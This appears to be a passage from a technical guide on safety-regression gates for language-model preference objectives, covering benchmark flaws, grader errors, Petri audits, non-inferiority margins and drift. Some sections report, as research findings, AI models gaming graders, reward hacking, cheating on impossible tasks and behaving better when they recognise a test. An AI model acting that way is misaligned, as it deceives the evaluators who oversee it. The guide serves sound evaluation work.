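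Faults in the test software can be just as damaging. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check of five safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and XSTest, on two 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers found a series of faults in their own pipeline that would have changed their main findings, including one they had introduced while repairing the others.

Scoring rules can fail too. R-Judge asks models whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe, and its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of alarms that were right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

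$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With π = 0.527, as in R-Judge, that is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beat five of the 21 real models they tested. Evaluators can catch such flaws with almost no effort by checking that the suite fails three dummy models: one that refuses everything, one that never changes its answer, and one that always reports 95% confidence.

### Safetywashing

Some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is their name for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score per model, using the first principal component, and correlated it with the models' safety scores. For the two calibration measures, they used MMLU accuracy in place of the combined capability score. They reversed safety scales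 where needed so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |

The negative figure means that more capable models were more sycophantic. Of the two calibration measures, the Brier score is less useful for a gate because it would largely test accuracy again. It is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true, so it falls when a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better.

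Wang and colleagues' results show that such correlations can change with the models tested and the score used. Across their first nine models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognised correlated with MMLU at 0.85, but across 20 models the correlation was 0.16. An R-Judge score that also counted the unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71 across the same 20 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64 across seven models) also disappeared when they tested 18. One link held up fairly well. After adjusting for general knowledge, models that carried out fewer harmful tasks as agents also resisted jailbreaks better (a correlation of 0.72). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so one would hope their results agree.

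A gate compares two models from the same checkpoint, and their capabilities usually differ far less than those of the 26 models in the safetywashing study. So even if scores on TruthfulQA or another test correlate highly with general capability, the test is worth keeping and running alongside a general knowledge test. If a candidate loses 4 points on both, it has probably become less capable overall. That is still a regression, but it needs a different fix than if the model had started repeating myths.

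### Errors by the scoring model

When a model grades the answers, its mistakes can shrink a real difference or create a false one. Suppose a fraction *p* of answers are harmful, and the grader misses a fraction *m* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

$$\hat{p} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

so if the grader makes the same kinds of error on two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*. Gautam and colleagues compared small graders with GPT-5, and the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, passed or played down 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as serious. Even with no false flags, such a grader would make a 10-point rise in serious failures look like 5.6 points. Two larger graders missed about 10%.

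Grader errors are worse when their rates differ between the two models. If 20% of each model's answers are harmful, and the grader misses 10% of the comparator's harmful answers but 40% of the candidate's because the candidate adds polite caveats, the measured rates are 18% and 12%. The candidate would then look safer only because of its style.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports several cases of a grader misled in this way. The grader gave one software library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. In another system, an optimizer learned to fill explanations with words the grader scored highly, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the system got no better at finding the actual problems.

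The usual safeguard is to compare the grader with people on a sample of answers, but a small sample can mislead badly. In a case Wahi published in September 2026, developers tuned a grader's instructions on 15 software directories until its scores matched the human ones on 12 of them (80%). With the same instructions, its scores matched on 28 of all 54 directories in the benchmark (51.9%). If the original 12 still matched, the grader agreed with people on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

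Part of the drop may come from the labels, because people had scored only the 15 directories and a second model, calibrated to their scores, had labelled the other 39. Rating code quality from 1 to 5 is also harder than deciding whether an answer is a refusal. Still, even without the tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would have been weak evidence, since that result is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%.

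Wahi's four rounds of rewriting the scoring criteria did not improve the grader. Having the grader write its reasons before its score, with the criteria unchanged, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

If a grader is used as a gate, the labelled sample used to check it should be separate from any material the developers used to write its instructions. The sample should include answers from both the candidate and the comparator. It should also include plenty of harmful answers, because if 95% of answers are harmless, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time.

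### Four methods on five dimensions

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025; published at EACL 2026) is the best example of a comparison with a checked grader. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO, then scored the models on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and "proactivity", which means offering a constructive alternative when refusing. The grader was Llama-3.1-70B. Expert annotators checked its grades on 1,920 answers and agreed 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

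DPO and KTO did best on factuality, and PPO best balanced conciseness and proactivity. The safety results are more relevant to building a gate. The table shows how often each model complied with a harmful request. The prompts in the first column come from the same source as the safety training data, and those in the other two come from elsewhere.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
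| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

DPO and ORPO are less than 6 points apart on familiar prompts but 47 points apart on DataAdvisor. A suite built from the same source as the training data would have made ORPO look nearly as safe as DPO, so a gate needs harmful requests from at least one source not used in training.

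The study's test of harmless requests could hardly have revealed over-refusal, because it used ordinary instructions rather than requests that look harmful. No model wrongly refused more than 2.2% of them at the sampling temperature used in the table. Janiak and colleagues also did not test sycophancy, jailbreaks or calibration, and they did not match the methods for how far each moved the model. Agreement of 98.4% is enough to trust the grader on large differences such as ORPO's, but the remaining error of 1.6 points is nearly as large as the gap between DPO and PPO on DataAdvisor.

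### Automated audits with Petri

Fixed benchmarks mostly use one or two messages, and some faults appear only after a longer exchange. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI model hold conversations with another to look for them. As Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes it, an audit has three roles:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement.
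2. An auditor model plays the user and invents the setting, including any tools and their output. It adapts to the replies of the target, the model under test, and can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy and deceiving the user.

In AuditBench, an investigator with only a chat interface recognised the models that defer to users in 17 of 64 runs, while one that could also read Petri's conversations recognised them in 41. But across all 14 behaviours, Petri's standard seeds slightly lowered the investigator's success rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%, because many of them concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations. Petri is good at finding the behaviours its seeds cover, so someone has to write seeds for the faults that preference training is likely to cause.

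Auditing with Petri is also slow and noisy. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, a full audit uses more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours, and costs a substantial amount in model fees. Evaluators can save money by running only the sycophancy seeds. Anthropic found a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85 between two sets of scores that the same judge gave the same conversations.

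Conversations vary more than that from run to run. With the similar tool that Gautam and colleagues tested, a single run typically missed the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. They report that the gap shrinks to 0.9 points after nine runs, but the ten-run average includes those nine runs, so 0.9 understates the error. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average would still typically be off by nearly 3 points, and the difference between two models' averages by about 4.

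An audit's set-up can affect its scores more than the model does. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents and varied only what the auditor could read. Giving the auditor records of one model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised that model's score for cheating on impossible tasks from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the effect appeared even when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. Giving the auditor a real codebase lowered another cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3. With one auditor, the codebase also raised one target's sycophancy score and lowered another's, so even a comparison between models can depend on the set-up.

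A stronger auditor does not necessarily make regressions easier to detect. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, all the ordinary models scored so low that the differences between them disappeared.

Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more realistic scenarios that cut explicit signs of such recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. The changes also made temptations less obvious, and some models did not notice them.

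In a gate, Petri is mainly useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, and Anthropic does not present it primarily as a benchmark. Evaluators should run the same seed instructions, auditor and judge on the candidate, the DPO comparator and a second DPO model trained with a new random seed, then read the conversations in which the candidate does worst. If they find a new fault, they can write a fixed test for it. Bloom, a companion tool (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), automates that step by generating many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and measuring how often it occurs. As positive controls, Anthropic used Claude models instructed to show one of ten quirks, and Bloom distinguished them from the ordinary model for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, people reading the answers found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so the control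 had no extra fault to detect.

### A suite in three tiers

No single suite is both practical to run on every candidate and sensitive enough for a final decision, so a reasonable compromise is to use three tiers of tests and send a candidate to the next tier only if it passes the current one.

| Tier | What it runs | What it is trusted to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes, for every candidate | About 500 short prompts each for plain harmful requests, harmless look-alikes, objections to right answers, and factual questions with confidence scores | Drops of 10 points or more, refusing nearly everything, unreadable output |
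| Hours, for candidates that look promising | Full benchmarks split by category, several kinds of jailbreak, many phrasings and repeated replies, corrections backed by evidence, new unpublished prompts, a grader checked against people | Losses of a few points in any of the five behaviours, and weaknesses to particular attacks |
| Days, for finalists | Repeated Petri audits, jailbreaks that adapt to the model, every seed and checkpoint in the comparison, people reading the conversations | Large faults that build up over a long conversation or that no fixed test covers |

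Sampling error sets the limit for the first tier. With 500 prompts and refusal rates near 50%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 94% of 10-point drops and just under half of 5-point drops, before accounting for variation between training seeds. The limits for the other two tiers are educated guesses until someone runs graded controls through those tiers.

The third tier covers more situations than the second but measures each one fewer times, so a clean audit is not a reason to dismiss a 4-point loss of refusals measured on thousands of prompts in the second tier. The first tier should raise few false alarms, even if it then misses some faults, because later tiers can catch a faulty candidate that gets through, but a harmless one that is rejected never reaches them.

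## Setting the thresholds that block a candidate

Once the tests are known to work, developers have to decide how large a loss should block a candidate. They can choose between two similar-sounding rules that often lead to opposite decisions. A *significance rule* blocks a candidate if its score is significantly worse than the comparator's. A *margin rule* passes a candidate only if the data rule out a loss as large as the non-inferiority margin.

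### One result, two verdicts

Suppose evaluators give the same 450 harmful prompts to a DPO comparator and a candidate. The candidate complies with 24 requests that the comparator refused, and refuses 15 that the comparator complied with. On the other 411, the two models do the same thing. The refusal rate has fallen by (24 − 15)/450, or 2.0 percentage points. With *b* refusals lost, *c* gained and *n* prompts, the standard error of the drop is

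$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

which here is 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the true drop runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. It includes zero, so the drop isn't significant and the significance rule passes the candidate.

Suppose the developers had set a margin of 3 points. The margin rule needs only an upper limit on the drop, so it uses a one-sided 95% bound, which is 1.645 standard errors above the measured value. This bound is 4.3 points, which exceeds the margin, so the candidate fails. The data are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss that the developers had said they would not accept.

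The table shows how often each rule would pass candidates with different true drops, assuming the test has 450 prompts and the two models disagree on about the same share of them.

| True drop in refusals | Passes the significance rule | Passes the margin rule (3 points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 97.5% | 70% |
| 1 point | 89% | 42% |
| 2 points | 70% | 18% |
| 3 points | 42% | 5% |
| 5 points | 5% | under 1% |

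The significance rule limits how often harmless candidates are blocked, while the margin rule limits how often harmful ones reach users. A small test makes the significance rule more lenient and the margin rule stricter. With only 150 prompts, a candidate that had lost 5 points would pass the significance rule 45% of the time, because a wide interval is more likely to include zero. A harmless candidate would pass the margin rule only 35% of the time. The significance rule therefore gives anyone who wants a candidate to pass a reason to test it less.

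*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives a starker example. If a model has lost 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10, a rule that blocks a model only when harm is detected releases it 56% of the time, while a margin rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

The significance rule is a sensible way to look for software faults, where the expected change is zero. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a version for checking whether a compressed or faster-running model has lost accuracy. It excludes the questions on which the two models agree and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. In the worked case, 24 of 39 changes are losses, which would happen by chance about 10% of the time. Kübler and colleagues warn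 that a model that barely passes may still be slightly worse.

With enough questions, a rule that blocks any statistically significant drop will block models for trivial losses. On about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues found a significant drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after changing the number format of its stored attention data. The upper bound on that drop is about 0.5 points, so the model would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

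*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) gives the separate label "no difference detected" to results whose interval includes zero but doesn't meet the conditions for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. The worked case fits this label. The reasonable response is to keep the comparator for now and, if the candidate is promising, to test it on more prompts.

Those extra prompts need to be planned in advance, because testing until a candidate passes gives a bad one repeated chances to pass. Zhang and colleagues treat a retry as a new attempt that needs new data or a sequential design fixed beforehand. A simple design checks the data at most twice and halves the permitted error rate for each check, from 5% to 2.5%.

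### How many prompts the margin rule needs

A test's power is the chance that it passes a candidate that deserves to pass. If the candidate has no true drop, the number of prompts for 80% power is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where *m* is the margin and *p_d* is the share of prompts on which the two models differ. The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.842 to the 80% power. In the worked case, *p_d* is 39/450, or 8.7%, and a 3-point margin requires about 600 prompts.

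*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses this formula to plan equivalence tests, which must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. The formula gives too few prompts for that purpose. With 600 prompts, the power to show equivalence within 3 points would be about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 825 prompts. The formula is right for a gate, which only needs to rule out a large loss because an improvement is no reason to block a candidate.

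| Margin | True drop | Error rate | Prompts for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 0 | 5% | about 600 |
| 3 points | 0 | 2.5% | about 760 |
| 3 points | 1 point | 5% | about 1,340 |
| 3 points | 2 points | 5% | about 5,360 |
| 1.5 points | 0 | 5% | about 2,380 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A small true loss also increases the number, because it puts the candidate's true performance closer to the limit. Developers who expect a good candidate's refusal rate to fall by one percentage point will need 1,340 prompts.

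The formula depends on how often the models disagree, not directly on how hard the prompts are. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their baselines, Singh found a median disagreement of 12%, with the middle half between 6.4% and 22.5%. Models trained with different objectives may disagree more than that. At 22.5% disagreement, the 3-point test needs about 1,550 prompts. A pilot comparing two DPO models trained with different seeds gives a first estimate of *p_d*, though a candidate may well differ from DPO on more prompts.

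Both models have to answer the same prompts. If they answered separate sets and each refused about 90% of requests, the worked test would need about 1,240 prompts per model.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose scores rarely change. They ran one model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions whose result was always the same. This nearly halved a 12,032-question benchmark and kept 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This filtering is riskier for a preference objective, because the requests that a DPO model always refuses may be the ones that a new objective affects. Removing half the prompts from a refusal test while keeping all the ones that change also turns a 3-point drop into a 6-point drop, so the margin has to double.

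Related prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Evaluators often put one harmful request into ten jailbreaks, or make eleven objections to one answer, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail others. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows that ignoring such groups makes intervals too narrow, and gives a non-inferiority test that accounts for them. For groups of *g* prompts whose results have a correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*g* − 1)*r*. If 600 prompts are 60 requests in ten versions each, with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the test is only as precise as one with about 160 unrelated prompts.

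### Training seeds

The standard error of 1.4 points covers only the choice of prompts. If evaluators trained both models again with new seeds, they would measure a different drop on the same prompts. With τ for the standard deviation of the drop across seeds and *k* for the number of seeds, the combined standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k}}$$

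This is slightly cautious, because averaging over seeds also removes part of the prompt noise.

When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro compared refusal erosion in two small models, the difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across seeds. If the drop from DPO to a candidate varies as much, a test with 600 prompts and one seed has a power of about 64% rather than 80%. Using three seeds raises the power to about 74%. Adding prompts can't make up for having only one seed, because even with unlimited prompts the upper bound would be 1.5 points above the measured drop, which is half of a 3-point margin.

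A direct method is to calculate the drop for each seed and treat those drops as the data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) does this with five training seeds. Suppose five seeds give drops of 2.0, 0.5, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.9 points. The mean is 0.9 and its standard error is 0.39. With five values, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 2.13 instead of 1.645, so the bound is 1.7 points and the candidate passes a 3-point margin. With three seeds, the multiplier is 2.92. These bounds apply to the prompts in the test. To also cover other prompts, evaluators can recalculate the mean many times on random resamples of both seeds and prompts.

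Random choices can affect results more than the methods being compared. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, repeating each with five random samples of the text used to tune the compression. In 5 of 8 comparisons, which method looked better depended on the sample.

### Choosing the margin

No published study seems to derive a margin for losses caused by preference objectives. The rules below come from medicine and other machine-learning tests, so developers can borrow the reasoning but not the numbers.

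The best starting point for setting a margin is the harm each failure would cause. If a product receives 20,000 requests a month in some category of harm, each percentage-point drop in the refusal rate means 200 more harmful answers a month. Developers who would accept at most 500 more have a margin of 2.5 points. They might accept almost no additional answers that explain how to build weapons, which would put that margin close to zero, so a single margin for all harmful requests makes little sense.

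The margin also has to allow for harmful answers that the grader misses. The smallest grader that Gautam and colleagues tested missed 44% of them, so with that grader a 3-point margin on true harm becomes 1.7 points of measured harm.

**Measurement noise** is one possible basis for setting a margin, since a margin too small for the test to resolve blocks nearly every candidate. Brom uses it to set a margin of 2 points for models that choose from a list of options, because 2,000 items can't resolve a smaller one, and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects this reasoning for drugs. Under the guideline, if a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant loss, the sponsor should admit that and not define an "arbitrary achievable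 margin".

The regulator's position is better for serious harms. Evaluators should set the margin according to the harm, then use as many prompts and seeds as the noise requires. If that test is too expensive, the developers at least know that they are releasing the model without assurance that any loss is within the margin. Brom's approach is reasonable for minor faults, where nobody can say whether 1 point or 2 would matter.

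**A share of the existing drug's benefit** is the usual basis for the threshold in drug trials. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), distinguishes the whole benefit of the existing drug (M1) from the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept (M2). Its example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for uncertainty. The FDA wanted a new drug to keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

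Chen and Pan apply a similar rule to image generators. Their margin is half the comparator's benefit, or twice the standard error of the starting model's score if that is larger. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, the comparator scored 56.0 and a model trained without outside feedback scored 44.9, so the margin was 5.55 points. Training had made that model worse than the untouched one, which scored 49.5. Half of the gain over the untouched model would have been only 3.25 points. Anyone using this rule has to say which model the benefit is measured against, because using a model damaged by training makes the margin too generous.

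For a preference objective, the natural baseline is the model before preference training. DPO lowered Tülu 3's sycophantic agreement rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, a benefit of 4.4 points. A 3-point margin would let a candidate lose two-thirds of that benefit, and preserving half would require a margin of 2.2 points. In OLMo-3-7B, DPO made sycophancy much worse, so there is no benefit to preserve and the candidate has to be compared with the starting model instead.

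Requiring a candidate to preserve half of the benefit allows too large a loss when the benefit is large. If safety training has raised refusals from 30% to 90%, the rule would allow a fall to 60%. The European Medicines Agency says that a drug's large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable, and that setting the margin as a fraction of the effect doesn't justify it clinically. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered trials, describes the usual remedy of calculating both margins and using the narrower one.

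**An absolute floor** does not depend on the comparator. Developers might require a model to refuse at least 95% of requests for help with self-harm, however many the DPO model refuses. This prevents a candidate from passing only because the comparator is poor, but showing that a model meets a high floor takes many prompts. Brom calculates how many correct answers in a row are needed to support such a claim with 95% confidence, and the same arithmetic applies to refusals. A floor of 95% takes 58 and a floor of 99% takes 298. A single failure raises both numbers.

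Whatever the basis for the margin, developers have to fix it before they see the scores. In a test close to one for sycophancy, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) checks whether a model's accuracy stays within 5 points of its usual level when another model challenges its answers. Its researchers set that margin before running the main comparison. The interval for the change in accuracy was −1.5 to +6.1 points for the model trained with their method, which passed, and −28.8 to −13.5 points for the base model, which failed.

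*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point margin was chosen after seeing the data. Two of its tests then narrowly missed the 5% limit, with adjusted *p*-values of 0.051. This is evidence of the researchers' honesty, since a slightly wider margin would have made both tests pass. It also shows how easily someone less scrupulous could get a pass by choosing the margin after seeing the data.

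Precedent alone is a weak justification for a threshold. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) puts its margin in context by citing medical trials, including one of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia that allowed 8 points. That margin may be right for testing a shorter course of antibiotics, but an 8-point drop in the refusal rate would be very large.

### What developers publish

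Published margins are rare. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and 5 gave too little information for a reader to assess them numerically.

Release documents for chat models tend to report scores without the thresholds that would block a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. Its system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, but doesn't give the score that would have stopped the release.

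Google's model cards are closer to a regression test because they report changes from an earlier model. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated safety tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for image prompts. It attributed part of the change to false alarms by the grader. Google didn't publish a margin for acceptable losses, so readers can't tell whether it considered these losses acceptable or decided that the tests were wrong.

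AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, publishes numerical limits. It grades a model by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference rate, "Fair" means up to three times, and "Poor" means more than that. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. These grades help buyers compare products, but they are too coarse for deciding whether to block a candidate, because a model's rate of unsafe answers could almost triple while its grade stayed "Good".

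### Several tests at once

A gate that covers all five side effects might have eight tests. If each is a significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance that a harmless candidate fails at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$$

The standard correction divides the 5% among the eight tests, which brings false alarms back to about 5% but makes every test less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model whose loss in one category was 2.2 points, slightly beyond the tolerance of 2.0. Under the corrected significance rule, the model was released 92.7% of the time with one category and 512 test items, and 99.7% of the time with 32 categories, because the test for each category was less sensitive.

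Margin tests need no such correction if the candidate must pass all of them. A candidate with an unacceptable loss in jailbreak resistance has at most a 5% chance of passing the jailbreak test, so its chance of passing every test is also at most 5%, however many tests there are. In the same simulation with 32 categories, the margin rule released the harmful model 2.6% of the time.

The cost falls on good candidates. If each of eight independent tests has 80% power, a candidate exactly as good as its comparator passes them all with probability

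$$0.8^8 = 0.17$$

To pass such a candidate 80% of the time, each test needs about 97% power. In the worked case, that takes about 1,220 prompts per test instead of 600. Real tests are rarely independent, and a candidate that does well on one refusal test will probably do well on another, so the true chance of passing them all is likely to be higher than 17%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their procedure on real classifiers of handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points, the procedure rejected every update, even those that raised average accuracy. A gate built from many small tests will do the same, and its developers may then be tempted to ignore it.

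One solution is to use each rule where its errors do the least damage. Developers can use the significance rule in quick tests of every candidate to discard the clearly bad ones. They can then apply the margin rule to the few candidates they might adopt, using tests large enough to give an acceptable candidate a reasonable chance of passing.

For the quick tests, Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results into one alarm. Pooling all the prompts works best when a model has become slightly worse at everything, while using the largest standardised drop works best when only one test is affected. Fisher's method, which combines the tests' *p*-values, performs between the two. The largest drop is the most useful of the three here because a side effect of a new objective may well show up in a single test.

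### Losses that block and losses that can be traded

A candidate usually reaches the gate because it is more helpful than DPO, and someone will propose accepting a small loss in exchange. The regulators disagree about such trades. The FDA guidance says that an important advantage elsewhere, such as better safety, may justify a larger margin. The European Medicines Agency draft does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin when planning a trial. The advantage counts later, in the overall judgement of benefits and risks, once the trial has demonstrated it. (The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and gives no advice on using these trials to evaluate safety, while the European draft includes safety among their aims.)

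The European approach suits a gate better, because the advantage on offer is nearly always a higher score from a helpfulness judge, and that is the measurement most likely to be inflated. Some losses should block a candidate however helpful it is:

- fewer refusals in any severe category, such as weapons or self-harm
- much lower resistance to any one kind of jailbreak
- more correct answers dropped under pressure than by the starting model, beyond the margin
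- more lies under pressure on a test such as MASK

An average gain in helpfulness does not compensate the people harmed by these faults, because they are often not the people who get the better answers. A user who has received a confident falsehood also can't easily tell that it is false.

Other losses mostly fall on the same users who benefit from the gains, and those users will notice them. A large improvement elsewhere could reasonably justify slightly more refusals of harmless requests, slightly more declined questions or a colder tone. More calibration error may be an acceptable trade in a writing assistant, but not in a product that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer.

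Developers should also decide in advance which losses they will accept in exchange for which gains. For example, they could allow over-refusal to rise by 3 points by default, and by up to 5 points if tests on a separate set of prompts confirm that helpfulness improved by a stated amount. No trade should let a candidate fall below an absolute floor.

Small permitted losses can also add up across tests. A candidate that lost 2 points on each of eight tests could pass every 3-point margin if the tests were large enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest also setting a margin for the average loss. With a 1-point margin, this candidate would almost certainly fail.

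### Drift and the fixed anchor

Small losses can accumulate if each candidate that passes becomes the next comparator. Suppose the DPO comparator refuses 90% of harmful requests and the margin is 3 points. A candidate that refuses 88% passes and becomes the comparator for the next, which passes at 86%. After five rounds of 2-point losses, the model refuses 80%, although every candidate was within the margin.

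Medical researchers call this biocreep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four treatments, each tested against the one before, that end up 40% less effective than the original standard of care. The problem gets worse when something makes a trial's two groups look alike. If 10% of the patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A saturated test or a grader that misses harmful answers has the same effect in a gate, because it makes a worse model look like its comparator.

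The remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed anchor, a model that stays the same from round to round. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials rather than only on the latest comparison between drugs. For preference objectives, the anchor can be the original DPO comparator, used alongside the starting model. In the example, the 86% candidate would be 4 points below the anchor, and a 3-point margin rule would pass it less than 5% of the time.

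Keeping an anchor takes little work, because evaluators can store its answers and reuse them. They also have to keep the model itself so it can answer new prompts, and they have to score old and new answers with the same grader. If the preference data or the starting checkpoint changes, comparing a candidate with the old anchor no longer isolates the effect of the objective. The developers then need to train a new DPO model with the new data or checkpoint and check it against the old anchor before replacing that anchor.

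Comparing candidates only with the anchor can miss the loss of later improvements. If several good candidates have raised the refusal rate from the anchor's 90% to 96%, a new one at 89% is still within 3 points of the anchor but 7 points below the current comparator. Each candidate should therefore have to pass against both.

Zhang and colleagues describe another option, a cumulative budget, in which the developers decide how much refusal they are willing to lose over the whole project, say 3 points, and count every accepted loss against that total. The error rate also needs an overall limit, because each round carries its own 5% chance of wrongly accepting a bad candidate. Over five rounds, a 1% error rate in each keeps the total at or below 5%. In the worked case, that raises the number of prompts needed for 80% power from about 600 to about 970.

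## Running the gate inside an automated search

When an AI system proposes and tests hundreds of objectives, some bad ones will pass by luck. The system can also use the test results to find objectives that score well without being safe. Testing only the final winner would give it less to exploit, but later proposals build on earlier successes. If an early candidate scores well because it weakens refusals, the search may spend days refining that flaw.

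Selecting on one score can also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day search in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrote another's code. The search kept 7 of 99 rewrites, each because it raised the score on a set of research tasks. That score did not measure reward hacking, which means raising a metric without doing the intended job. Yet the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% on 38 test cases from a kind of task the search had not used.

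This change was favourable, but Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused it. One likely reason it was favourable is that the agent saw one set of scores while it worked, and the search selected rewrites using another set that the agent never saw. Tricks that raised only the visible scores therefore didn't help a rewrite survive. A search that selects objectives using a helpfulness judge has no similar protection for refusals.

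### Four stages

Running every test on every candidate would cost too much, so the tests get more expensive as the number of candidates shrinks:

1. Before any training, check that the candidate's code works and that its loss rewards the right answer.
2. Train one model with each surviving candidate and run the quick tests, discarding those that are clearly worse than DPO.
3. Put about five finalists through the full comparison and the full test suite, with new seeds and new prompts.
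4. Run the held-out test once, on the candidate that the developers intend to adopt.

At four GPU-hours per training run, putting 100 candidates through the 36-run comparison would take 14,400 GPU-hours. Training each candidate once and running the full comparison on only five would take 1,120 GPU-hours.

*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops the first stage furthest. Its system uses a language model to write preference objectives for planning routes and schedules, where the better of two solutions is the one with the lower cost. A candidate objective must run within a time limit and return finite losses and gradients. Its gradients must change sign when the better and worse solutions swap places, and its loss must stay nearly the same when all the costs are rescaled. If it gives some pairs more weight than others, the weights must vary enough to matter.

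The swapping check would need to be stricter for language models. At ρ = 0, where every pair starts, DiscoPOP's loss rises with ρ when it should fall. Swapping the answers still reverses the gradients there, so the loss would pass the check at that point. Checking directly that the loss falls as ρ rises would flag DiscoPOP for a closer look.

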